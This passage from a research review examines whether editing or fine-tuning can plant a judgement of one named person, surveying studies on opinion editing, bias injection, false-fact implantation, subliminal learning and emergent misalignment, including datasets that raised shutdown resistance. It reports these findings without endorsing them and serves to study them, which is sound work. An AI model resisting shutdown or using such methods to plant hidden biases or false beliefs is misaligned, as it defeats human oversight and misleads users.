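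An edit can do well on these measures while changing little more than which word follows a name. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods on two newer models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In one example, the edit changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, from French to English. The edited model also completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". When the researchers edited in the statement that her mother tongue was not English, the model still gave "English" as her mother tongue. All nine methods failed the negation test on all four datasets.

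Liu and colleagues suspect that the edits link the name to the answer largely regardless of the words in between. If so, an edit to Pryke might make "crook" more likely even after "Dunstan Pryke is not a", which would be a word association and hardly a judgement. Negation is an awkward test, though, because people usually deny things that someone might otherwise believe. "Her mother tongue is not English" is a natural sentence about someone whom readers take for an English speaker. In their other test, which avoids this problem, the researchers asked the edited models whether the new fact was true or false. Every editing method did much worse on this than when the model only had to produce the new answer.

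### Editing what a politician supports

In the largest study of edits to opinions, *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 positions held by 261 American public figures, such as Donald Trump's opposition to higher taxes on the wealthy. They took these from OnTheIssues, a website that records speeches and votes, and kept only positions that the models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, could already recall. For each position, they tried to make the models attribute the opposite view to the same person.

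These positions are facts about what a politician supports, not the model's judgement of the politician. A model that wrongly describes Kamala Harris as an opponent of higher taxes might rate her higher, lower or the same. But like judgements, positions rest on evidence that the model may also have stored, so an edit can change the conclusion without changing the evidence.

Cao and colleagues compared eight methods. One was the rank-one edit. Four were kinds of fine-tuning: FT-M (which retrains a single layer), LoRA, its variant AdaLoRA, and direct preference optimisation (DPO). The other three (ActAdd, CAA and BiPO) steer the activations without changing the weights.

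GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 2. An answer got 0 if it didn't clearly state the new position, 1 if it stated the position with no evidence, unsourced evidence or evidence against it, and 2 if it stated the position and supported it with evidence attributed to a source, whether or not the evidence was true. The researchers checked the scores for 200 edits by hand and agreed with every score for the rank-one edit and FT-M.

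The tests covered efficacy (the original question), generalisation (other ways of asking it), persistence (a challenge from the user) and locality (questions the edit shouldn't affect). For locality, the score measures whether the model still gives the original, true position, so a high score means that the edit did little damage. These are some of the results for Llama:

| Method | Original question | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after analysis | Challenge | Same person, other issue | Other person, same issue |
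|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.04 | 0% | 1.7% | 0.02 | 1.73 | 1.74 |
| Rank-one edit | 0.99 | 94.5% | 33.0% | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| FT-M | 1.00 | 81.7% | 9.1% | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 60.6% | 1.0% | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| AdaLoRA | 1.00 | 57.4% | 3.5% | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| DPO | 0.75 | 46.5% | 28.2% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| ActAdd | 0.26 | 17.0% | 10.6% | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
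| CAA | 0.25 | 52.2% | 14.1% | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| BiPO | 0.54 | 7.4% | 13.1% | 0.13 | 1.26 | 1.09 |

Steering mostly failed, perhaps because a direction computed from one true position and its opposite is unreliable. The rank-one edit and three of the four kinds of fine-tuning scored about 1 on the original question, but answers with such scores can differ. After a rank-one edit, Llama stated that Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership and then stopped. Mistral gave the same false position, but added that this was "a bit misleading" and described a bill she had co-written to ban assault weapons. The study doesn't report how often edited models cited contrary evidence.

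Mistral's answer suggests that the edit changed what the model states first but not everything else it had stored about Harris. The multiple-choice results also suggest this. After a rank-one edit, Llama chose the new position 94.5 per cent of the time when it only had to give a letter, but succeeded only 33 per cent of the time when it had to analyse the evidence first. With LoRA, the figure fell from 60.6 to 1 per cent. Part of the drop comes from stricter marking, since an answer given after analysis counted only if the analysis cited sourced evidence for it. But we would also expect a drop if the model could still work out the old position from facts that the edit hadn't changed.

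A judgement could behave the same way. An edited model might call Pryke a saint when asked for one word, but recall the falsified safety records when asked to explain. The edit would then have added a verdict keyed to Pryke's name without removing the facts from which the model could construct one.

The locality results are the most surprising. After a rank-one edit, Llama still gave the right position on the same person's other issues in at most 8 per cent of cases, since its average score was 0.08 and any clear statement of the original position scores at least 1. It did better with other people's positions on the edited issue, scoring 0.75, which means it got between 38 and 75 per cent right. LoRA damaged both, preserving at most 4 per cent of the same person's other positions and at most 1 per cent of other people's positions on the edited issue. The scores don't show what the models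 answered instead, since an opposite position, no position and nonsense all count as 0.

Word order may explain why the rank-one edit damaged the same person's other positions so much. In "What is Kamala Harris's position on gun ownership?", her name comes before the issue, so the vector at her name is the same whatever issue follows. If the key comes from her name, as in the original method, the edited layer adds the same new value in questions about guns, taxes and abortion. Later layers would have to limit its effect to questions about guns, but the optimiser found the value using only a question about guns.

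This would matter less for a judgement, which should be available whatever the question about the person. A rank-one edit might therefore suit "Pryke is bad" better than "Pryke opposes higher ferry taxes". But the experimenter would still have to check that the model could recall Pryke's other attributes. If an edit makes the model call Pryke a crook but also destroys its information about his ferries, the edit has damaged the model's representation of him as well as adding a judgement.

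In the persistence test, a user tells the edited model that Harris is well known for supporting higher taxes on the wealthy and asks why it claims the opposite. After a rank-one edit, Llama's score fell only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.91, but after FT-M it fell from 1.00 to 0.48. Mistral's score fell from 1.30 to 0.98 after a rank-one edit and from 1.09 to 0.66 after FT-M.

Cao and colleagues also developed a stronger method that makes the edited model support the new position with consistent evidence. It raised the score on the original question to between 1.64 and 1.90, but these edits also weakened when the user kept challenging the model. In a three-turn conversation, Llama's score with the stronger form of the rank-one edit fell from 1.71 to 0.65 after the first challenge and to 0 after the second, while Mistral's fell from 1.84 to 1.09 and then to 0.57.

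The models may have returned to the old position because they still stored it. They may also have been agreeing with the user, as Cao and colleagues point out. Challenging true, unedited positions in the same way would help separate these explanations. If the models abandoned those just as readily, the challenge would reveal little about how the edit had changed their weights.

### Does one biased sentence spread?

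If writing one negative statement about a group into a model made it more negative about other groups, this would support the general-disposition account. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) make a similar claim in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, that writing in a single biased sentence can make a model more biased even on unrelated questions.

One edit injects the sentence "Poor performer in math is female." The model is then told that a girl and a boy have newly joined a maths class, and is asked for the gender of the poor performer. The unbiased answer is that nobody can tell. With the rank-one edit, the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that matched the injected stereotype rose from 44 to 92 per cent for gender and from 14.8 to 100 per cent for race. Some edits were much less effective when the question was reworded. In Vicuna-7b, the gender edits raised the share from 20 to 96 per cent on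 the original questions, but only from 0 to 24 per cent on reworded ones, such as whether the poor performer is male or female.

To test whether the bias spreads, Chen and colleagues injected one biased sentence at a time into Llama 3 8B and then asked it questions from BBQ, a standard bias test. They averaged the results over five sentences for each type of bias. After rank-one edits about gender, the bias score rose for gender and also for race, religion and sexual orientation. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also raised scores across several types, while putting the biased sentence in the prompt had much less effect.

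However, this bias score is the percentage of answers other than "unknown" or an equivalent, so it doesn't measure how negatively the model judges anyone. One question describes a Native American man and an African American man applying for something and asks the race of the good candidate. Both "Native American" and "African American" count as biased, even though either answer is favourable to the group it names. A model that guesses more often will therefore get a higher bias score, even if its guesses don't favour any group overall.

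The edit could easily make a model guess more often, because it replaces "unknown" with "female" as the answer to this kind of question. The models' scores for general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so the edits hadn't simply broken them, but those tests don't measure whether a model answers "unknown" when it should.

A better test would count only answers that match a stereotype. It would also include a harmless edit that replaces "unknown" with a definite answer, such as the colour of an umbrella that the text never describes. If that edit raised the bias score just as much, the apparent spread of bias would come from the model guessing more often. The result shows that a small edit can have wide effects, but not that a bad opinion of one group spread to others.

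### Editing the model's own opinions

*Editing Personality For Large Language Models* (2023) seems to be the closest anyone has come to editing a model's opinion of a named person. Mao, Wang and colleagues assembled 2,000 topics, including Coldplay, Justin Bieber and the French town of Arras, and tried to make a model sound extraverted, agreeable or neurotic when a user asks for its opinion of one of them. In their examples, the extraverted answer says Arras is worth a visit, while the neurotic one says it may be beautiful but is just another place.

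Researchers tested a weight-editing method called MEND, in which a second network, trained in advance, converts one example into a change to the model's weights. A classifier found the intended trait in 35.5 per cent of GPT-J's edited answers and 29.8 per cent of those from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Guessing among three equally common traits would give about 33 per cent. These figures exclude the incoherent text that MEND sometimes produced. Putting examples in Llama's prompt, without changing any weights, produced the intended trait in 72 per cent of answers.

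These poor results don't show that opinions are harder to edit than facts. The edits had to change the manner of a whole answer, whereas factual edits are usually tested on a single word. The measure also mattered, since MEND did better than the prompts on both models when Mao and colleagues scored the edits by the probability the model gave to prewritten answers. And a personality trait isn't a judgement, since a neurotic fan can worry about a band and still love it.

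Later work with the same topics has changed activations instead of weights. In *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) told 11 open models to answer with a particular personality and trained probes to detect which one. The probes worked best in the middle and upper layers. The researchers then used them to shift the activations at every layer as a model wrote its answer, which could change the personality even when the prompt asked for a different one. But the probes had learned to detect an instruction in the prompt, not a stored opinion, and the shift wasn't tied to a particular topic, so it was closer to a general disposition than to an association with one topic.

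### What an edit can show about storage

Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits as evidence of where GPT stores facts, since the edits worked best at the tokens and layers that causal tracing had identified. The results of Hase and colleagues, described earlier, cast doubt on this inference, and so does Cao and colleagues' study of politicians. When they made the rank-one edit at layer 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 or 13 of Llama, the score on the original question was always between 0.99 and 1.01. Llama can't have stored the same position in six different layers and only there each time, so a successful edit at one layer is little evidence that the position was stored in that layer.

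Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed how misleading a successful edit can be. They tried to make the answers of Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, more truthful. First they followed an existing method, using probes to find the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones and steering the activations there. This made the answers more truthful, while steering 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, so the model seemed to represent truthfulness in the heads that the probes had found.

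They then replaced the steering vectors with small weight changes optimised to make the model prefer true answers. At the 16 chosen heads, this worked about as well as optimising all the heads. But it often worked just as well at the same random heads where steering had failed. They also optimised 24 heads one at a time. Five were enough on their own, and none of those five had a high probe score.

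The successful edits at random heads didn't show that truthfulness was stored there, because an optimiser can produce the behaviour from many places. The earlier failures at those heads didn't show that they were unsuitable, since a better method succeeded. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that a location encodes the behaviour. They tested only truthfulness in one fairly old model, but the reasoning is general.

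*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason not to read much into a failed edit. The researchers tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. AlphaEdit, a newer relative of the rank-one edit, often installed one aspect of a fact without the rest, and the edited model seldom used the fact in related tasks, such as writing software for an oven. The researchers had much more success training an adapter on 40,000 invented documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

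Since both methods change the weights, AlphaEdit's failure can't mean the weights were unable to hold the fact. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the documents supplied far more detail, and Slocum and colleagues had to break each story into single-sentence claims before AlphaEdit could use it. So if a one-sentence edit failed to give a model a coherent bad opinion of Pryke, the sentence might just have contained too little information. Training on judgements, which a later section covers, may have quite different effects.

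### What would be evidence for a keyed association?

One could start by writing a negative verdict on Pryke into a model and checking whether it behaves like a judgement. If it does, the model should reject "Dunstan Pryke is a decent man" as false, describe his character in words that weren't in the edit, and perhaps write him a colder reference. It should still recall the facts about his ferries, and its verdicts on Haske and the dentist shouldn't change. These results would show that a model can hold a judgement tied to one person, which no published edit seems to have established.

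To find out what ordinary training does, an experimenter needs a model that learned the verdict that way. The experimenter could then restore some of the weights to their values before that training and check whether the verdict disappears. Unlike an optimised edit, this can't introduce a new mechanism that suppresses the behaviour. Suppose that restoring one matrix removed the verdict on Pryke but left the facts about him and the verdicts on other people intact, while restoring other matrices did nothing. That would be good evidence for a keyed association. If no single matrix had this effect, the verdict might still be keyed but stored in several layers.

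The experimenter could also calculate how much valence the change in a matrix adds for each person:

v·(W₁ − W₀)k

Here W₀ and W₁ are the matrix before and after training, k is the key at a person's name in the trained model, and v is the valence direction. On the keyed-association account, this quantity should be strongly negative for Pryke in at least one layer and close to zero for everyone else. On the general-disposition account, it should be negative for many people. If the model constructs its judgement, the changed weights should mainly add descriptions of Pryke's deeds, and weights that training hardly altered should turn those descriptions into negative valence.

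Editing a fact about Pryke would test constructed judgement more directly. The experimenter could change "falsified safety records" to "won a safety award" without editing the trained verdict. If the model now judges Pryke favourably, its verdict depended on that fact. If it still judges him harshly, it may have a separate verdict stored under his name, but the experimenter would first have to check that the edit had really changed the fact. Mistral could attribute a new position on guns to Harris and still recall her bill to ban assault weapons. An edited model might likewise credit Pryke with a safety award and still recall the people who drowned.

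## Does a trained-in judgement stay with its target?

A rank-one edit starts from a key for one name, but ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights in whatever way makes the training texts more probable. If every text condemns Dunstan Pryke, a model that has become harsher about everyone may predict those texts as well as one that has become harsher only about him. An experimenter therefore has to test the trained model on other people to find out how far the judgement spreads.

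No published study seems to have tested this with a model trained to condemn one named person. But researchers have trained models on beliefs about themselves, bad advice, favourite sports teams and fair answers about men and women, and then tested them on something else.

### Training on a belief about the self

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on Beck's cognitive model, the theory of human psychology behind cognitive behavioural therapy. According to this theory, a single belief about oneself, such as being worthless, shapes a person's immediate reactions, ways of coping, memories and explanations of events. Wu, Li and colleagues trained language models only on the immediate reactions and tested whether the rest changed too.

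The researchers used six beliefs in three pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 short first-person replies to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who held it. At most 1.2 per cent of these replies contained a word that named a belief. They then trained a separate adapter for each belief in each of ten open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

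Clinicians wrote 96 test situations, each with a question and six possible replies, one for each belief. The researchers counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. They analysed five kinds of question that the training hadn't covered: how the speaker describes themselves, what rules they live by, how they cope, what they notice or remember, and how they explain events.

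Before training, the models chose each belief in 16.7 per cent of cases on average, the rate expected by chance. Afterwards they chose the trained belief 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points more often, depending on the model. This increase was about as large as the increase for immediate reactions, the only kind of reply in the training data.

Wu and colleagues checked several simpler explanations for the shift. Adapters trained on neutral replies to the same events did not produce it. None of the test replies appeared word for word in the training data. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was still 15 points on the third of the questions where the matching reply had the smallest advantage in similarity to the training data.

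A general change in valence explains only part of the result. If training on "worthless" replies had only made a model more negative, "worthless" should have made up a third of its choices among the three negative beliefs. Averaged over all six beliefs, the trained belief made up 46 to 52 per cent of the choices with the same valence. However, the models did not always separate similar beliefs. Training on "unlovable" replies raised the share of "worthless" choices by 13.7 points and the share of "unlovable" choices by only 9.5.

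Another check makes it less clear that the models acquired a belief. The researchers measured how probable each reply was after the bare prompt "Say something" and subtracted this from its score in the test. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift fell from over 20 points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the trained belief over others of the same valence. Much of the change was therefore a tendency to produce that kind of reply in any situation, which fits a general, though rather shallow, disposition.

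### The model, Sam and Jordan

The same study comes closest to testing whether a judgement stays with one person. For three of the models, the researchers presented the training sentences as the model's own replies, as the thoughts of someone called Sam, as entries in the model's own thought record, or as examples on a therapy worksheet. They measured how far each model's choices about itself moved towards the trained belief.

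| Shift in points | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Sam's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Model's thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Attributing the thoughts to Sam reduced the shift by only about a fifth to a quarter. The pronoun can't explain the reduction, because the thought record was in the first person and had less effect than the report about Sam. Wu and colleagues think the first format had a larger effect because the model produced the sentences as its own replies.

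They also rewrote the test so that it asked about Sam, and again so that it asked about Jordan, who never appeared in the training data. If training on Sam's thoughts ties the belief to him, choices about Sam should move further than the model's choices about itself, and training on the model's own replies should do the reverse. The researchers measured this as an interaction:

(shift for Sam − shift for self, after training on Sam's thoughts) − (shift for Sam − shift for self, after training on own replies)

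The interaction was 3.8 points in Llama, 2.3 in Qwen and 3.4 in Gemma. Each figure is a difference between two differences, so the gap between two people in any one model can be smaller than the interaction. For example, the interaction would be 3.8 points if choices about Sam moved 1.9 points more than choices about the self after one kind of training, and 1.9 points less after the other.

This small effect supports keyed association, since the models connected the belief to the person whose thoughts they had learned. But within each presentation, the shifts for the model itself, Sam and Jordan differed by at most 2.4 points. If keyed association were the whole explanation, Jordan's score should not have moved. Constructed judgement does not easily explain Jordan's shift either, because the models had learned no facts about him from which to derive a judgement. Most of the change across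 the three therefore fits a general disposition.

How much this implies about Pryke is uncertain. The rewritten test asks how Sam reacts, what he notices and how he explains events. A model that chooses the "worthless" replies may be predicting that Sam has a low opinion of himself, without having a low opinion of Sam. A kind friend who thought Sam had low self-esteem could choose the same replies. The test therefore measures the model's judgement of Sam only indirectly, through the beliefs about himself that the model attributes to him.

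A trained-in judgement also spreads easily to Jordan, because the name comes with no biography. The model may answer from its picture of an ordinary person, which the training may have changed. Its judgement of a well-known dentist with a long record of good works might have changed much less. The training also did not push the models to distinguish between people, since no example showed Sam feeling worthless and somebody else feeling fine.

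A steering experiment also fits the general-disposition account. For each belief, the researchers subtracted the untrained model's activations from the trained model's, using only the 12 test questions about immediate reactions, and averaged the differences. They then added the resulting vector to the untrained model's activations at every token in one layer. With the best settings, this moved choices on the other kinds of question by 13.9 points in Llama, 5.8 in Qwen and 7.5 in Gemma, or about 30 to 60 per cent of the effect of training. The vector is the same whoever is named in the prompt, so part of the adapters' effect doesn't require an association with a person.

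The adapters changed only the attention matrices and left the MLP weights as they were, so the shift did not require a new entry in the MLP key-value memories where researchers have located much of factual recall. This does not show that models store beliefs in attention and facts in MLPs, because the experimenters chose which matrices to train. Geva and colleagues found single attention heads that mapped names to facts, so attention can also hold information about particular entities. Adapters on the MLP layers might have tied the belief more closely to Sam.

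### From answers about the self to other tasks

A disposition would matter little if it affected only answers to questionnaires, so Wu and colleagues tested five sets of adapters, from three models, on tasks unrelated to the training data. They predicted beforehand which pair of beliefs would have the largest effect on each task. In one task, the models answered 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, with "I don't know" added as an option.

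Models trained on "incapable" replies gave the "I don't know" option a probability 6.8 to 15.8 percentage points higher than models trained on "capable" ones did. Without that option, the two versions answered about equally many questions correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the difference. On questions that both could answer, the "incapable" version was still 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose "I don't know". In Qwen3 8B, the probability was 20.3 per cent for the "incapable" version and 3.6 per cent for the "capable" one. The phrase occurred in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" training replies, so the models can't have simply copied it.

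Training on the "worthless" replies had its largest effect on a different behaviour, making models less likely to state a need of their own, such as rest or fair treatment. So some of the effects appeared where the belief was relevant, as one would expect if the models derived behaviour from it. The researchers also put the belief in the prompt of a model without an adapter, which reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. A model can therefore work out at least some consequences of such a belief by itself, whether it gets the belief from training or from the prompt.

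Other effects were less selective. Stated confidence, trust in others and the tendency to give up on hard problems each changed with several or all of the negative beliefs. The training seems to have produced both a specific belief and a general gloominess. If training on Pryke did the same, the model might distrust his safety records because it had learned that he was dishonest, and also judge everyone's business plans slightly more harshly.

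Emergent misalignment is a much better-known case of narrow training with wide effects. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 in models trained on insecure code, and a version of the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and encouragement of extreme sports.

Wu and colleagues tested public adapters of those three kinds on Llama 3.1 8B with the eight open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues had used. GPT-4o rated 17.4 per cent of the answers as misaligned after the financial training, 8.9 per cent after the medical training and 9.5 per cent after the sports training. Without an adapter, the model gave no misaligned answers in 800 attempts. The effect extends far beyond the training data, but even with the worst adapter, more than four fifths of the answers were not rated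 misaligned.

The adapters trained on beliefs about the self gave at most one misaligned answer in 800. A model can thus acquire a very negative attitude in one respect without becoming generally misaligned. How far a change spreads depends on what the training data contain, so the rule "narrow training spreads widely" is too crude to predict the effect of training on texts about Pryke.

Emergent misalignment can also spread from one character in a conversation to another. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) examined which tasks models predict the user will choose. Ordinary chat models' predictions were biased towards harmless tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sports and financial adapters reversed this bias and the medical one erased it. None of the training examples contained anything about what users prefer. In Qwen 2.5 the bias weakened but remained,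 and the 32-billion-parameter version changed least.

The paper interprets this as the assistant's new preferences leaking into the model's prediction of the user. Much as with Sam and Jordan, training on one character changed how the model represented another that the training data had never described. But the adapters trained the models to give bad advice, which doesn't require a negative judgement of anyone.

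### A liking for one animal

Subliminal learning appears to do the opposite, since its result can be very specific. A teacher model with some trait generates training data that never mention the trait, and a student model trained on these data acquires it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which the data were number sequences, code or written-out reasoning, and the traits included preferences for particular animals and trees.

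A student model trained on lists of numbers can come to prefer a particular animal, even though nothing in the lists connects that animal with anything good. A model can therefore acquire a judgement about a specific target without training on texts that pair its name with praise or blame.

A preference for one animal also doesn't show that the student's other evaluations stayed the same. Suppose training raises a model's evaluation of owls by 2 points and of every other bird by 1.9. The model may now say "owl" every time it is asked for its favourite bird, but that answer shows only which bird it rates highest, not how its ratings of the others changed. To measure spillover, an experimenter would have to ask for a separate rating of each bird, and of some things that aren't birds.

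Some evidence suggests that a trained-in judgement can spread to similar targets. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that models with a trained-in liking for Catholicism or Stalin also named closely related favourites, such as Eastern Orthodoxy for Catholicism. The judgement may be attached to a description that several targets share. If so, training a model to condemn Pryke might change its judgement of other ferry owners more than its judgement of dentists.

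Subliminal learning could also confound the experiment with Pryke. If a language model writes the training texts, it may pass on attitudes that no reader would notice in them. A change in the trained model's verdict on the dentist might then come from the writing model rather than from the verdict on Pryke. The experimenter should therefore have the writing model produce a second set of texts without any verdict on Pryke, and train a comparison model on those.

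### Brands, teams and groups

Models have plenty of opinions about consumer brands. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, and also to recommend one and say which they would pick. For running shoes, the models typically named Nike but picked Brooks. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories, and the picks were mostly smaller or more specialised brands.

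To find out where this taste comes from, Parikh examined three families of open models with published versions from each stage of training. The main change came with direct preference optimisation, which increased the models' preference for the panel's pick over the famous name by 11, 16 and 24 percentage points when they were given a fixed list of brands. But the preference data contained almost no brand comparisons. One family was trained on 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A search of these pairs for requests for advice in the 26 categories found only three preferred answers and one rejected answer that named the panel's pick first.

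The verdicts on Nike and Brooks therefore changed although training had hardly mentioned either brand in this connection. The models may have developed a general preference for specialist products and applied it to what they already knew about each brand. If so, they would be constructing each verdict from a general disposition, even though the result looks brand-specific. An experimenter who tested only running shoes might wrongly conclude that training had stored a bad verdict under "Nike" and a good one under "Brooks".

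Parikh is cautious about the cause because the search could have missed indirect associations in the data. He suspects that the models that judged the training answers passed on their own preferences. In the one model family with a single judge, training moved picks towards the judge's preferred brand by 8 points (uncertainty range 2 to 14). The timing is also less clear for one model, whose sampled answers changed in the following stage of training.

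Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained the preference directly. He used fewer than 100 examples to train one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name sports teams from the American South as its favourites, and fewer than 100 to train another to name teams from coastal states. He expected the first model to become more conservative and the second more liberal, in line with the politics of the regions.

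Both trained models changed their answers to nine political questions. The original model rated its support for the US immigration enforcement agency ICE at 5 out of 9, while the trained models often gave 0. However, the two trained models gave mostly similar answers, and neither moved clearly to the left or right. If a liking for the teams had spread to the politics of their regions, the two models' answers should have differed more.

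Terry offers two explanations unrelated to the teams. The original model normally denies having opinions, and the training examples may have taught it to express some. The training may also have made it less coherent. When he asked the models to explain their most extreme ratings, some of the answers contradicted the rating, and one was about taco ingredients. Without the other model for comparison, the Southern model's political changes could have been mistaken for spillover from a liking for Southern teams.

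Greater willingness to answer may also explain some results about social groups. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models to answer questions about men and women fairly, then tested them on age, religion, disability and other attributes. The questions came from BBQ, the bias test described earlier. In half of them, the text doesn't contain enough information, so the right answer is "unknown", while in the rest it identifies the right person.

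Overall accuracy improved for every attribute, so training about one group affected answers about others, mostly for the better. But on questions without enough information to answer them, all three models became less accurate about physical appearance, and Llama also became less accurate about sexual orientation and disability. As with the bias score Chen and colleagues used, these errors may only mean that the models guessed more often, not that their guesses followed the stereotype.

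The improvements are also hard to interpret. Paraschou and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same style of question, and acknowledge that they can't fully separate learning about fairness from learning the format. Before training, Mistral 7B often ignored the instruction to answer with a single letter, which counted as an error. Part of its large improvement came from following that instruction more often.

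*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, by Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), reports spillover from methods other than fine-tuning. They tried to reduce one kind of bias at a time in ten models, by subtracting a bias direction from the activations, editing weights or adding instructions to the prompt. This often changed other kinds of bias, sometimes for the worse. Some spillover is expected if the directions for different groups overlap, because subtracting one then removes part of another. The results make it harder to assume that a change aimed at one group will leave others unaffected, though they don't show what fine-tuning does.

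In all these studies, it is hard to know in advance what to test. Ye and colleagues investigated how hard by searching for small training sets that look ordinary but increase one of eight unrelated behaviours in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Two of the behaviours were preferences, one for academia and one for the Trisolarans, an alien civilisation in Liu Cixin's science fiction. Others included resisting shutdown and writing as if in the nineteenth century.

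They found 6,575 such datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers. When they trained five other models on them, 72 per cent of the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five. Then 21 machine-learning researchers read samples and guessed which behaviour each dataset would produce. They were right 63 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, because most of the datasets produced more than one of the eight behaviours.

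The datasets came from a deliberate search, so their number doesn't show how often ordinary training has such effects. Some of the effects didn't reappear when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. Training on 67 per cent of the datasets in the guessing test made the model resist shutdown more often, but the researchers think this happened because the model engaged with questions about shutdown that it used to answer with a disclaimer. A model trained on blunt statements about Pryke might likewise start to give blunt opinions of other people, including opinions it would have given before training if it hadn't declined to answer.

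A measure of spillover should therefore separate how often a model gives a verdict from how negative its verdicts are. Suppose that before training it declined 90 per cent of questions about a dentist's character and gave a negative verdict in 2 per cent. After training it declines none and gives a negative verdict in 20 per cent. The number of negative verdicts has risen tenfold, but they make up 20 per cent of the verdicts it gives both before and after training.

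### Narrowing the spread with contrasting examples

Most of these training sets contained little that would keep a change narrow. A developer who wanted the model to condemn only Pryke could add texts that treat other people neutrally. If the model became harsher about everyone, it would predict those texts badly, and the optimiser would correct this.

The rank-one adapter from the first section shows how this could work. Suppose that the vector at a person's name is the sum of a part c that all names share and a part that is unique to the person, so that Pryke's vector is c + p. Let all these parts have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. The adapter adds negative valence in proportion to a·h, where h is the vector at the name, and training on Pryke requires

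a·(c + p) = 1

Many vectors a satisfy this equation. Gradient descent, the usual training method, finds the shortest one if a starts at zero, and this is a = (c + p)/2. For someone who never appeared in training, with the vector c + q, the adapter then adds

a·(c + q) = ½

Half of the verdict on Pryke therefore spreads to everyone else, although the training texts mention only him. Now add texts about n other people that require a·h = 0 for each of them. The adapter has to rely less on the shared part, and the amount that reaches someone never mentioned falls to

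1 / (n + 2)

With one other person it is a third, with eight a tenth, and with 98 a hundredth. These numbers are only an illustration, because real names don't overlap this evenly and real training changes many layers at once. But they show that wide spread after one-sided training doesn't prove that a model can't hold a judgement of one person, since the training may never have required the model to do so.

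The choice of contrasting people matters too. If they are all dentists who did nothing wrong, the model can fit the training texts by condemning anyone who owns a ferry. Contrasting texts about other ferry owners would rule that out, but the model could still condemn everyone who falsifies records. Separating the verdict on Pryke from a verdict on his deeds requires neutral remarks about someone who did the same things, such as Leonard Haske.

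The main evidence on mixed data comes from Wu and colleagues, who varied the belief and not the person. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced between 20 and 80 per cent of the replies for each negative belief, either with neutral replies or with replies from the other two negative beliefs. They then measured how specific the result was:

specificity = shift towards the target belief − average shift towards the other two negative beliefs

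Specificity tended to rise with the share of replies that expressed the target belief when the replacements were neutral. It was 6.2 points lower when the replacements expressed the other negative beliefs instead. Part of this difference comes from the design, because when only a fifth of the replies express worthlessness and the rest express the other two beliefs, training pushes the model more towards those beliefs than towards the target.

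The result suggests that neutral material weakens a trained belief, while similar but competing material blurs it. It doesn't show whether contrast can confine a belief to one person, because every reply in the mixture was the model's own. Testing this would require training data in which Sam reacts as though he were worthless and Jordan reacts to the same events without distress. The calculation above predicts that training on such data would widen the gap between Sam and people who never appeared in it.

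Contrast also affects the experiment with Pryke and Haske proposed earlier. Its training texts include neutral remarks about Haske and harmless facts about a dentist, and both would discourage a general disposition. If the dentist's score hardly changed, the texts about him might be the reason. The experimenter should therefore test people whom the training texts never mention, and train another copy of the model on the texts about Pryke alone. If unmentioned people score worse only in that copy, the spread came from the choice of training data, and the model could keep the judgement with Pryke when the texts included neutral material about other people.

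## What does such training change inside the model?

Suppose a developer trains a model to condemn Dunstan Pryke, and the model also becomes harsher about a dentist who never appeared in the training texts. The training might have added the same negative shift to the model's activations whoever the prompt mentions. Or it might have tied the shift to Pryke's name, and some of it affects the dentist because the activation vectors at the two names are similar. The model's answers could look the same in both cases, so researchers compare its activations before and after training.

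### One vector for many prompts

The main evidence for a constant push comes from Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They use "out-of-context reasoning" to mean that a fine-tuned model reaches a conclusion that no single training example states. They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on four tasks of this kind.

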